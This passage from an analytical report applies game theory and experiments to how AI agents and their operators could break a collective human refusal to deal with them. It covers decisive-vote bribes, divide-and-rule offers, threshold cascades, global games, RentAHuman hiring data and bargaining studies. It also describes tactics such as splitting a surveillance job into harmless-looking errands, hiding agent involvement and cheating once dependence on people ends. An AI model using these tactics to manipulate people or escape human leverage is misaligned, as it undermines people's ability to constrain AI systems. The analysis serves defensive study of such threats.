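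The AI side can influence these expectations by how it makes its offers. As Rasmusen and colleagues point out, a seller gains nothing from an exclusive contract that fails to exclude anyone, so customers may take the offer itself as a sign that it will succeed. A seller can also set a very short deadline so customers have no time to consult one another.

Groups that miss the first round of offers may do much worse. In the model in Genicot and Ray's *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), a buyer first makes good offers to several parties at once. It then approaches the rest one by one with far lower offers, close to the worst that any of them could get without a deal. If the buyer can return to the same party repeatedly, the parties can sometimes hold out for a while, but they eventually accept. In the ten-group example, the seven remaining groups would face these low offers, with nothing to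 gain from refusing and three competitors already supplying the AI side.

### Paying only for decisive votes

The AI side might not have to pay even the 11.4. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes control a committee's decision at no cost, provided it can reward decisive votes differently from others.

In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green area together and vote on whether to sell it to a property developer. Two votes are enough to approve the sale, which would cost each neighbour, say, $10,000. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns him a penny. If the other two split, his yes vote approves the sale, but the developer covers his loss and he still gets the penny. Voting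 yes is better for him in either case. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies in bribes.

The AI side could promise each of the ten groups 0.01 more than the group would have won by refusing. A group that accepted alone would get 5.01. If two accepted, each would get 3.90, and if three accepted, each would get 2.51. If four or more accepted, each would get only 0.01, because it would have won nothing by refusing. Every group does better by accepting, whatever the others do, so all ten accept and the AI side pays 0.10 in total. The AI side would also profit if only a few accepted. It would pay about 5 and save 15 if one group accepted, and pay about 7.8 and save 30 if two did.

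Dal Bó considers several defences. The scheme fails under a unanimity rule, because every vote in favour is then decisive. It also fails if the briber cannot see how members voted, because it must then use simpler bribes. The developer, for example, would have to cover two neighbours' losses in full to be sure of approval. A secret ballot can therefore protect a committee, but it would not protect a joint refusal to supply the AI side with labour or electricity, because the AI side would know which groups were supplying it.

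A more useful defence is to penalise anyone who votes yes, whatever the result. Legislators face such a penalty when their constituents can see how they voted. In the ten-group example, a group that left might forfeit a bond. The AI side would have to cover the bonds of at least four groups, because no single departure is decisive when four leave. A bond of 1 per group would raise the price of breaking the refusal from almost nothing to about 4, or to about 20 with a bond of 5.

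### Laboratory tests of exclusive contracts

In another paper titled *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) ran an experiment in which one participant played a seller and two others played buyers. The seller offered the buyers exclusive contracts, and a rival could profitably enter the market only if enough buyers refused to sign. In some sessions the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, which made the game resemble a stag hunt, while in others it could offer them different terms. Some buyers could exchange non-binding messages before deciding whether to sign.

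Landeo and Spier found that when the seller had to make equal offers, communication between buyers made exclusion less likely and sellers' offers more generous. Letting the seller discriminate raised the exclusion rate only when buyers could communicate. Divide-and-rule offers were also more common when buyers could talk, probably because they can then agree to reject a poor offer made to both, so the seller has to make one of them a good offer.

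Communication among human groups may therefore change the AI side's tactics without keeping the groups united in refusing. Messages helped more in Cason and Mui's experiments on resistance to a ruler, but the payment to the favoured group in those experiments was small and fixed, whereas Landeo and Spier's sellers chose how much to offer.

Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude profitably, as the theory of private offers would suggest. Exclusion was significantly more common when the seller chose the buyers' payoffs than when the experimenters fixed them. Buyers may have inferred something from the seller's choice of offer, which would fit the idea that an offer can itself signal success. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, a follow-up experiment, added a fourth participant who played the rival. Letting the rival talk to the buyers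 reduced exclusion and led to better offers, so a group may find it easier to refuse if someone outside it has a stake in the refusal's success.

*Naked exclusion in the lab* tested offers made in sequence. As theory predicts, sellers who approached buyers one at a time kept rivals out more successfully than those who made all their offers at once. But they paid substantial sums, where theory predicts small ones. In many bargaining experiments, people turn down small offers even when refusing loses them money, and a buyer who does so can break the chain of reasoning that makes exclusion nearly free. The prices of almost nothing in the ten-group example are therefore less believable than the 11.4, which gives each group at least as much as it could win by refusing after the earlier groups have sold.

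### How an AI agent differs from other buyers

Negotiation also has a cost, which matters most when the groups consist of many small parties. Suppose each of the ten groups is made up of 1,000 equal firms that decide separately, and the AI side's output rises steadily until 3,000 firms deal with it. Buying off those 3,000 firms one after another costs about 8.4 in payments, somewhat less than before. If each contract also cost 0.014 to negotiate, the total would be 50, and buying them off would be pointless. If negotiating each contract cost a hundredth of that, it would add only about 0.4 to the total. A human buyer might give up where an AI agent would not, because the agent can write to thousands of firms at once and adjust each offer to the recipient. Agents already make very small payments in large numbers.

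Easy communication can also help the sellers. Firms could use their own agents to tell one another about offers, and Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely when customers can communicate easily. The experiments suggest that communication would defeat low offers made to everyone more reliably than generous offers made to a few.

An AI agent may find it harder to persuade groups that it will pay. If the AI side intends to pay but groups put the chance of payment at one half, they will want twice as much, and the cost of breaking the refusal rises from 11.4 to about 22.8. If they put the chance below about 23 per cent, the cost exceeds 50 and the AI side does better to settle with all ten groups. An AI side that does not intend to pay can promise any amount, so a very generous offer may be a reason for suspicion.

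Models of bribery usually assume that the briber keeps its word. Dal Bó justifies this by reputation, since a large corporation that deals with one legislature after another has reason to honour its promises. The same could be true of an AI side that expects to face more refusals. Suppose that after each refusal there is a chance p of another like it, and that an AI side that once cheats can never buy off anyone again. Cheating saves it 11.4 now but costs it 38.6 in every later refusal, so it does better to pay if

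11.4 < 38.6p/(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 0.23. This is a fairly easy condition to meet while the AI side depends on people. It is much harder to meet if the deal itself ends that dependence. A firm that sells agents the robots they need to run their own power stations has nothing left to withhold when the last instalment falls due, and there may never be another refusal for the AI side to worry about.

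Payment in advance would remove the seller's risk, but the seller could then take the money and go back to refusing. The AI side would also need money before it had gained anything from the deal. Under current law an agent owns nothing, so its owner would have to pay or guarantee payment. A seller can sue a company that breaks a contract, but could not sue an agent that had escaped its owner's control. The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would let a seller sue the agent itself, at least while courts could still enforce a judgment. This would make trade safer, but it would also make it cheaper to buy off people who are refusing, because sellers would no longer ask for extra money to cover the risk of non-payment.

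A program on a blockchain could hold the payment and release it once a group had delivered. It could also carry out Dal Bó's scheme, if it had reliable information about which other groups had sold. Without such an arrangement, the scheme depends heavily on trust, because a group has to believe it would get 5 if it were the only one to leave. The AI side could not build a record of making such payments, because it makes them only when the scheme goes wrong.

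### What would settle the price

The price depends most directly on how many groups the AI side needs. If it needed six of the ten instead of three, and each added the same amount to its output, it would have to pay six groups to leave, for a total of about 22. If it needed only one, a single payment of 5 would be enough.

The terms of actual deals would show what kind of offer the AI side was making. High prices for the first few sellers and very low ones for the rest would point to divide and rule. If even the first sellers accepted very little, they probably expected that the refusal would fail, and better communication among the refusers might raise the price. If sellers asked for cash in advance or a guarantee from the agent's owner, that would suggest they didn't trust the agent, and the extra they demanded for accepting later payment would measure their distrust.

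Researchers could also repeat Landeo and Spier's experiment with an AI agent as the seller of exclusive contracts and people as the buyers. In some sessions the experimenters would guarantee the agent's promises, and in others the agent could break them after the buyers signed. The difference in what buyers demanded would show how much more an AI agent has to pay when people can't be sure it will keep its promises. Some of the buyers should be organised groups with time to consult lawyers, since a lone student with a few minutes to decide may be much cheaper to win over than a government or a large firm.

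## When one defection leads to others

Once the AI side (AI agents and the people they serve) has paid a few members to leave a refusal, others may follow for little or no further payment. This is called a cascade. Whether one starts, and how far it goes, depends on each member's threshold, the number or share of others who must defect before that member does.

### How one firm can decide the outcome

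In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices in which what a person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others choose the same thing. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, voting and the adoption of new products.

The same model can describe 100 firms that have agreed not to deal with AI agents. One firm will deal with them even if nobody else does, so its threshold is 0. A second firm will deal once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on up to a firm with a threshold of 99. After the first firm signs a contract, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 firms are dealing with AI agents.

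If one firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first firm still signs, but no other firm will sign second, so 99 firms keep refusing. The two sets of firms are almost identical, yet a reporter would probably describe the first set as eager to deal and the second as loyal apart from one rogue. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

The calculation works for any set of thresholds. Write F(r) for the share of firms whose threshold is r or less. If a share r(t) has defected by one date, the share that has defected by the next is

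r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and defection stops spreading when F(r) = r.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, the cascade stops after about six people. When it is slightly higher, almost everyone joins in. A wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and at some point there are enough of them to set off the rest. Two refusals can therefore end very differently even if their members are equally committed on average.

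In the ten-group example, the AI side's offer to each group determines how many others must leave before that group will. As in the assurance game, a group offered 4 will leave once one other group has left. A group offered 3 will wait until two others have left, and a group offered 1 will wait until three have.

Firms may also pay more attention to some defectors than to others. Suppose 48 of 100 firms have defected and a firm with a threshold of 50 per cent is still refusing. It has 20 close competitors, 15 of which have defected, and it gives each of them twice the weight of any other firm. The defectors count for 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so the firm defects too. But such ties can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100.

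Chance also matters. Imagine a large population of firms in which 1 per cent have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and draw groups of 100 from it at random. About 37 per cent of the groups would contain no firm willing to go first. Another 14 per cent would contain exactly one such firm but none willing to go second. Just over half of the groups would therefore see at most one defection, even though all the groups came from the same population.

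This variation would help an AI side that could keep trying with new groups. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of starting a large cascade, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of starting at least one.

### Why a refusal can look firm until it collapses

Thresholds are hard to observe, partly because people have reasons to hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran used this concealment to explain why no one foresaw some major revolutions. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A government that looks unshakeable may lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger.

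Kuran later applied the idea to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argues that East Europeans hid their hostility to these governments so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

Members of a joint refusal could mislead one another in the same way. A firm that wants to deal with AI agents may praise the refusal in public because it fears a boycott or an angry regulator. Suppose that in each of two refusals, one firm out of 100 has defected. In the first, the other 99 would never deal. In the second, their thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. The two refusals look the same from outside. If one more firm leaves each, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy, the first refusal still has 98 members. The second loses everyone, because two defectors are enough to make the two firms with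 a threshold of 2 leave, the resulting four are enough for the next two, and so on.

Hidden preferences can help the refusers for a while. An AI side that believes their public statements will overestimate what it stands to lose, and may offer better terms than it needs to. But the AI side can test those statements with private offers, and a firm may tell a potential buyer what it would not tell its fellow members. An AI agent that negotiated with thousands of firms could learn how weak a refusal was before the firms did.

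Even with hidden doubters, a refusal may hold more often than it collapses. In *When do institutions suddenly collapse*, Lustick and Miodownik used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model explains why political cascades are possible but rare.

### When members have to guess what others will do

Granovetter's firms act in turn and can see who has already defected. If contracts are secret, or if everyone has to decide at about the same time, each firm has to guess what the others are doing. Economists model this with global games, in which each player has slightly different private information about the situation.

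Suppose a refusal has many small members and collapses if a share s of them defects. Defecting costs c, which might be a fine or lost customers, and earns 1 if the refusal collapses. A defector therefore gets 1 − c if the refusal collapses and −c if it survives, while a member that keeps refusing gets 0 either way. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan use the same payoffs in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007) to study runs on banks, attacks on currencies and uprisings against dictators.

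If everyone knows s exactly and it is between 0 and 1, the members are in an assurance game. Collapse and survival are both stable, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will happen.

Morris and Shin, in *Global Games* (2000), show that a small amount of private uncertainty can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that each member has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of s and defects if the estimate is below some cutoff. A member whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether its estimate is higher or lower than most. As far as it can tell, the share of others with lower estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Those others will defect, so the probability that enough of them defect to break the refusal is 1 − s. The member's expected gain from defecting is

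(1 − s) − c

A member at the cutoff must be indifferent between defecting and refusing, so this gain has to be zero. The cutoff is therefore 1 − c, and when the errors in the estimates are very small, the refusal collapses whenever

s < 1 − c

With a penalty of 0.3, the refusal collapses if fewer than 70 per cent of the members can break it by defecting. Suppose breaking it takes 60 per cent. A member who thinks every level of defection equally likely sees a 40 per cent chance of gaining 1. That is an expected gain of 0.4, which is more than the penalty, so the member defects. If breaking it takes 80 per cent, the expected gain is only 0.2 and the member keeps refusing.

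No other cutoff is stable, as long as members can't rule out that the refusal is so weak it will fail anyway or so strong that nothing could break it. Members with extremely low estimates will defect whatever they expect of others. Members with slightly higher estimates know this, so they defect too, which gives the next members a reason to do the same. A similar chain of reasoning starts with members who have extremely high estimates and are sure to refuse. Morris and Shin show that the two chains lead to the same cutoff.

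Members may bring down a refusal that they all want to keep. Suppose a successful refusal would also give every member a benefit of 5, including any that had defected. Each would get 5 if all refused, but only 0.7 if all defected with a penalty of 0.3. The refusal would still collapse at the same point, because no small member could save it alone and each would get the 5 anyway if it survived.

The penalty matters only relative to the gain from defecting. If a defector gains G instead of 1 when the refusal collapses, the condition becomes s < 1 − c/G. The ten-group refusal fails when 30 per cent of its members leave, so by this rule the penalty would have to be more than 70 per cent of the gain to prevent collapse. This is only a rough guide for ten groups, because the model assumes that each member is too small to affect the outcome.

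The effect of a fine also depends on whether defectors still have to pay it if the refusal collapses. A fine imposed by the refusers may lapse once there is nobody left to collect it. A defector would then lose c only if the refusal survived, and the refusal would collapse whenever s was below 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 0.3, letting the fine lapse raises this limit from 70 to about 77 per cent. If a refusal fails when 30 per cent leave, a fine that lapses would have to be more than 2.3 times the gain to protect it, compared with 0.7 times for one that defectors always pay. Depositing a bond with an outside party would be one way to make sure they pay.

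Preparations can strengthen a refusal even if nobody uses them. In Morris and Shin's model of currency crises, larger foreign reserves make an attack less likely because speculators become less confident that others will attack. A strike fund could likewise make firms or workers less likely to defect by raising the share of members who would have to leave before the refusal failed.

### The effect of public news

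The prediction of a single outcome holds only if private information is good compared with what everyone knows in common. Each member learns something from a public announcement about both the refusal and what the other members now believe. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

Angeletos and colleagues give the exact condition that guarantees a single outcome in their version of the model. If public information leaves everyone with a typical error of 10 percentage points about the share needed to break the refusal, each member's private information must have a typical error of about 2.5 points or less. If private information is less accurate than that, both collapse and survival can be stable, as they were when everyone knew s exactly. A trusted public report on the refusal could therefore steady it or break it,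 depending on what members expect others to conclude.

A refusal that survives one wave of defection is less likely to face another. Members who know that an earlier wave failed also know that the refusal is not extremely weak, so none of them is still certain to defect regardless of what the others do. Angeletos and colleagues find that there is then always an equilibrium in which nobody defects again. After a large failed wave, a new one becomes possible only once members have gained much more private information. This weakens the earlier calculation of a 65 per cent chance of success in ten attempts, which assumed that each attempt faced a new group.

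However, past success is reassuring only if the refusal is still as strong as it was. If AI agents learn to do without some human suppliers, it will take fewer defections to break the refusal. Angeletos and colleagues show that a bad enough change of this kind can make a new attack inevitable. With a penalty of 0.3, a refusal might survive when 80 per cent of members must defect to break it but collapse when only 60 per cent must, even if its members have not changed their minds about anything else.

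### Experiments on tipping

The experiments below concern social conventions, which resemble refusals in that each person does better by doing what most others do. Earlier estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10 per cent of a population in some simulations to nearly 40 per cent in work on women in organisations.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed minority, making up 15 to 35 per cent of each group, who always typed the same alternative name.

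In the five groups where the minority was 21 per cent or less, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent figure to hold in every setting. In their model, the required minority is larger when people remember more past rounds, and slightly larger when they are biased towards the existing convention. The experiment also included nothing like a bribe, because one name was as good as another once everyone used it. It supports the idea that a committed minority can change what people expect of one another, but it gives no estimate of how many defectors would break a collective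 refusal that was making its participants richer.

A later and larger experiment made one choice more profitable than the other. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), studied 1,020 people in 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each period, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, which allowed it to become the norm. Then individual members began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. When a pair chose different colours, both members paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had made the less common choice.

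This let the researchers calculate a tipping threshold in advance. If b is the extra gain from the better colour and p is the largest possible penalty, the threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

For example, a gain equal to 40 per cent of the largest penalty gives a threshold of 30 per cent. Once 30 per cent of people have switched, even those who don't expect to influence anyone gain by switching too. Because a few people must be willing to switch before the threshold is reached, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would abandon blue if the threshold was below about 35 per cent and keep it otherwise. They tested thresholds of 23, 30 and 43 per cent, and also let some societies set the penalty themselves. Their predictions were correct in 96 per cent of the societies.

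If the same formula applied to firms, a refusal would hold as long as the largest penalty was more than about 3.3 times the gain from dealing. But the penalty in the experiment fell on both members of a mismatched pair, whereas a loyal firm might lose nothing when another firm defects.

The people who switched first tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity. The societies that chose their own penalties set them too high and stayed with blue after it had become the worse choice. Social pressure might therefore keep a group refusing to deal with AI agents for longer than its members would like, but it could equally keep firms dealing with the agents after most regretted it. Andreoni and colleagues found that giving people a common understanding of the benefits of change helped.

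### Tipping towards refusal

Refusal can also spread by cascade. If firms will refuse to deal with AI agents once enough others do, a few committed refusers may bring in the next firms, and those may bring in more. Centola's committed minorities did not represent defectors in particular, so a minority that refused under any circumstances could have the same effect.

Starting a refusal may take many more parties than ending one. In the ten-group example, the AI side needs only three suppliers, so a refusal by fewer than eight groups wins nothing. If a group can always get 1 by dealing, it does better to refuse only when at least seven others are refusing. Seven committed groups are therefore needed to bring in the other three, while three departures are enough to end a refusal by all ten. A pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed could help, because the first groups to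 sign would risk nothing while they waited.

Committed refusers can also stop a cascade that has already begun, but how many other firms they keep from defecting depends on their thresholds. In the example of the 100 firms with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose the ten firms with thresholds from 40 to 49 decide never to deal. The cascade stops after 40 defections because the next firm is waiting for 50, so the 50 firms with higher thresholds keep refusing too. If the ten firms with the highest thresholds make the same decision instead, the other 90 all defect. Organisers would therefore gain more by getting waverers to commit than by getting commitments from their most loyal supporters. They could gain most by persuading the one firm that was willing to go first, but then the refusal would depend on no other firm taking its place.

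### Measuring thresholds

The studies above did not measure anyone's willingness to deal with AI agents, and the thresholds of the 100 firms are invented. To predict a cascade, researchers would need to know how many others must deal before each firm will, and which other firms it watches. They would also need to know what a defector loses and how many suppliers the AI side can do without. Averages would not be enough, because raising one firm's threshold from 1 to 2 can cut the number of defectors from 100 to one.

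If firms were hiding their preferences, asking them directly would produce misleading answers. Anonymous surveys or real, confidential offers might help. Sign-ups by people willing to work for AI agents identify some of those with low thresholds but provide no information about the rest.

The dates of firms' contracts would show whether defections came in clusters. But firms may leave at the same time because the AI side has raised its offer to all of them, rather than because they are following one another. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every firm the same offer and tell a randomly chosen group how many others had already made a deal. If the informed firms accepted more often as the reported number rose, defection would be spreading from firm to firm. If the number made no difference, the size of the offer would matter more than what other firms had done.

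## Whether individuals refuse AI agents when dealing with them pays

The threshold models assume that each person has some point at which they will deal with AI agents. Evidence about how people behave comes from a website where agents can hire workers and from bargaining experiments. Nearly all of this evidence involves a human behind the AI, so "the AI side" here means the agents together with the people who run them.

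### Sign-ups, applications and work done

RentAHuman, the errands website, opened in February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rate, then wait for offers or apply for posted tasks. According to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, the site early on displayed 164,457 people and 81 AI agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people per agent. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of the launch. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

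All these figures come from the platform, and the number of real people may be much lower. A misconfigured database exposed 187,714 users' email addresses in March, according to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), the German newspaper Die Zeit reported that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that no bookings had been completed. That account is second-hand, from a company promoting its own AI tools.

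Even an accurate count of sign-ups would show little about refusal, because signing up is free and commits nobody to a task. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran, joined mostly out of curiosity. Applications are better evidence, and on 20 February Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 visible listings with 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per listing. Some people probably applied for many tasks, but thousands of applications for errands advertised as work for AI agents suggest that plenty of people had no firm objection to working for them.

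Few of these applications led to work. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can ask for hundreds of people. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown suggests that requesters had filled only about 295 of them. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. As a test, one of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

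Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, had a similar experience. Futurism reported that he asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default of $50, and heard nothing. He got no offers at $5 either, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, so he began applying for tasks. One listing offered $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He earned nothing in two days, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

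Many of the tasks were publicity for AI. In the launch week, an agent called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that some of the nonsense tasks were meant to feed the hype about agents. Some later tasks did lead to payment. Pérez Colomé reported that in October a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours with a similar sign.

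Like most requesters, the artist was human. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks visible on 31 May, about half of them already cancelled. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from 20 displayed names. RentAHuman shows that many people are willing to work for AI agents, but not that agents have hired many of them.

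The company's income is also weak evidence of hiring. Liteplo claimed $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*. Artificial Studio reports that some users paid $10 a month for a verification service that promised to show them to agents more often. Fees from 2,000 such users would account for all of that revenue, even if no agent hired them.

### What a surplus of workers does to pay

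Rogers cut his rate because nobody was hiring him. Mohseni's Proposition 8 implies that when many people can do the same errand, pay will fall towards the least they would accept.

Suppose that 29 people apply for a task that needs one person, and that the lowest pay they would accept is spread evenly between $5 and $50. If they undercut one another until only one is left, the winner gets the second-lowest of these amounts, which averages $8. The average rises to $11 if about half of them refuse on principle to work for AI agents, leaving 14, and to $27.50 if nine in ten refuse, leaving three.

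When some workers refuse to work for AI agents, pay can rise for the others long before any task goes undone. The gain would be smaller if the people who most needed money were also the least likely to refuse, because the remaining workers would accept lower pay than the average applicant.

Actual prices on RentAHuman did not fall this far. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median of $25 per worker, with 37.5 per cent of listings under $10. Requesters usually set the price in advance, so the surplus of workers led to a queue of applicants. The queue's length suggests that many requesters could have paid less, though those who post tasks for publicity may not care about the price.

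### When workers cannot tell who is hiring

People can refuse to work for an AI agent only if they know that it is one. In February, 99 of the 303 listings reached RentAHuman through software connections designed for agents and other programs. The platform labelled the requester as human in all 99 cases. People can use these connections too, so some of the labels may have been correct, but Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers had no reliable way to tell whether a requester was human.

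Workers may also not know what a task is for. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent told to find out someone's daily routine. The agent asks one worker to report when a person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and another to note which car is parked at a third. Each errand looks harmless, so workers who would have refused the whole job might do part of it. AIs facing a joint refusal could split up their requests in the same way, or hire through companies that did not mention AI.

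RentAHuman itself turned some people away, telling JURIST's commentator during registration that its paid tasks were not available in Iran. That rule kept him out regardless of whether he or other workers were willing to work for an agent.

### Bargaining with players labelled AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested how people treat counterparts they believe are AI. They analysed the choices of 2,234 participants recruited online in the United States, who played in groups of three. In each round, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. In fact, all the players were people, and none knew whether the others saw them as human or AI. Each group played ten rounds, and one round chosen at random determined a cash bonus.

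The table shows the average results in groups that contained both labels.

| | Players labelled human | Players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which they joined the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings per round when they joined the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of the gap to worse terms when these players were in a deal, and 29 per cent to their being in fewer deals. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

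The bias appeared in the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.33 points on average and the AI 2.39. They may have thought the AI deserved less, or that it would accept less. The experiment cannot separate these motives, and only the first would give people a reason to refuse an AI that offered good terms.

The two-player deals come closest to a test of defection, because a person who made one with the AI left another human out. When players labelled human could choose between a human and an AI, they made 62.9 per cent of their two-player deals with the human and 37.1 per cent with the AI. The share with the human would be 50 per cent if they were indifferent and 100 per cent if they refused to deal with AI at all, so the result is about a quarter of the way from indifference to refusal.

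People also gave up little by favouring the human, because both opponents had the same 12 points to divide and the AI could not offer a bribe on top. To refuse a bribe, people would have to choose the human even when the AI offered them more. With less than £1 at stake per round, the experiment is also weak evidence of how they would treat an offer worth a month's wages.

Some groups read that the AI was acting for a human, and others read that it was acting independently. The gap was £0.148 a round in the first case and £0.160 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An owner who sends an agent to bargain may therefore get worse terms than one who bargains in person. That gives owners a reason to hide the agent's involvement, which is easy on a site like RentAHuman.

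### Low offers and broken promises

An AI side trying to buy people off would often make an offer that they could only accept or reject. Economists study such offers with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003), people responded to proposed splits of $10 and rejected low offers more often when they believed a person had made them than when they believed a computer had.

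If people feel less insulted by a low offer from a machine, an AI agent might buy them off for less than a human could. But the computer in that experiment was not bargaining for anyone, and an agent working for a rich company may provoke more resentment. Godazgar and colleagues cite later research suggesting that people may judge an AI's offers as less appropriate, even when it acts for someone else.

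They also cite experiments in which people were less generous to AI partners than to human ones. Proposed explanations include that people are willing to exploit an AI that cooperates and feel they owe it less in return. In their own experiment, players kept slightly more in two-player deals when their partner was labelled AI (5.37 points compared with 5.26), but the difference was not statistically clear.

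Someone who takes an agent's money without doing the work is still dealing with it, but if many people did this, paying people to cooperate would be less useful to the AI side. RentAHuman's requesters can protect themselves by withholding payment until they have proof. YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent of the tasks required a photograph and 31 per cent required evidence of the worker's identity. These checks make it harder to refuse secretly, since someone who only pretended to cooperate would not get paid. They also shift the risk of being cheated onto the worker, who has to do the work first.

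### How many people would have to refuse

The marketplace and the experiment are compatible, since people may prefer to deal with other humans and still accept an AI agent's money. RentAHuman's users chose to look for this kind of work, so they are probably more willing than most people to do it. The experiment did not select people who wanted to work for AI, but it measured which partners people preferred, not whether they would refuse an AI agent's money.

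For simple errands, the AI side can ignore the average person's attitude as long as it can find a few willing workers. The median listing had 29 applicants. If it needed one person and each applicant independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be only 5 per cent. Each applicant's chance of refusing would have to reach about 98 per cent for the task to have an even chance of going undone. Listings with many places are easier to disrupt. Across all 303 listings there were about four applications per place, so losing 76 per cent of applications would have left fewer applications than places.

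A dislike of AI could still make buying people off more expensive. In the ten-group example, breaking the refusal with public offers costs the AI side 11.4 and saves it 50. If every group demanded 50% more because the buyer was an AI, the cost would rise to 17.1. Dislike would have to raise the price more than fourfold before the offers cost more than they saved, and nothing in the bargaining experiment suggests an effect that large.

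A consumer boycott of an AI company can have some effect without near-unanimous support. If a tenth of the customers cancel their subscriptions, the company loses about a tenth of its subscription income, because the remaining customers do not buy more to make up for it. Workers do not have the same leverage, because when only a tenth of the applicants for an errand refuse it, another applicant can usually take their place.

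The effect of a boycott would be visible in cancellations and lost revenue. Survey answers and signed pledges require no sacrifice, so they may overstate how many people would give up a service they find useful. Customers also have to avoid similar services. Otherwise, a boycott of one AI company may mostly send business to its rivals, which would hurt that company without reducing what people spend on AI agents.

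## Which side the owners of AI agents take

A joint refusal to deal with AI agents costs their owners money. Founders, investors and employees with shares receive part of whatever the AI side gains, so they may want the refusal to fail even if their own country joins it. In Park and Tegmark's model, they would be collaborationists, members who expect to do well if the AI side wins.

"The AI side" here means AI agents and the companies that run them. The owners of those companies count as humans and belong to the ten groups.

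### When an owner loses by refusing

In the ten-group example, a refusal by all ten groups cuts the AI side's gain from 100 to 50 and wins each group 5. A group entitled to a share q of the AI side's gains therefore wins 5 as a refuser and loses 50q as an owner. Refusal makes it worse off if

50q > 5

which is true of any group with more than 10 per cent. If each of the ten groups has exactly 10 per cent, humans already own the entire AI side. Each group then wins 5 and loses 5, so the refusal only moves money from one of its pockets to another.

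Owners are also cheaper to buy off. When one group leaves a refusal of ten, the AI side keeps 65 instead of 50, and an owner gets its share of the extra 15. It also bears its share of any payment b that the AI side makes to it, so it leaves if

b(1 − q) + 15q > 5

| Group's share of the AI side's gains | Change in its income if all ten refuse | Payment that makes it leave first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5 | 5 |
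| 5% | +2.5 | 4.47 |
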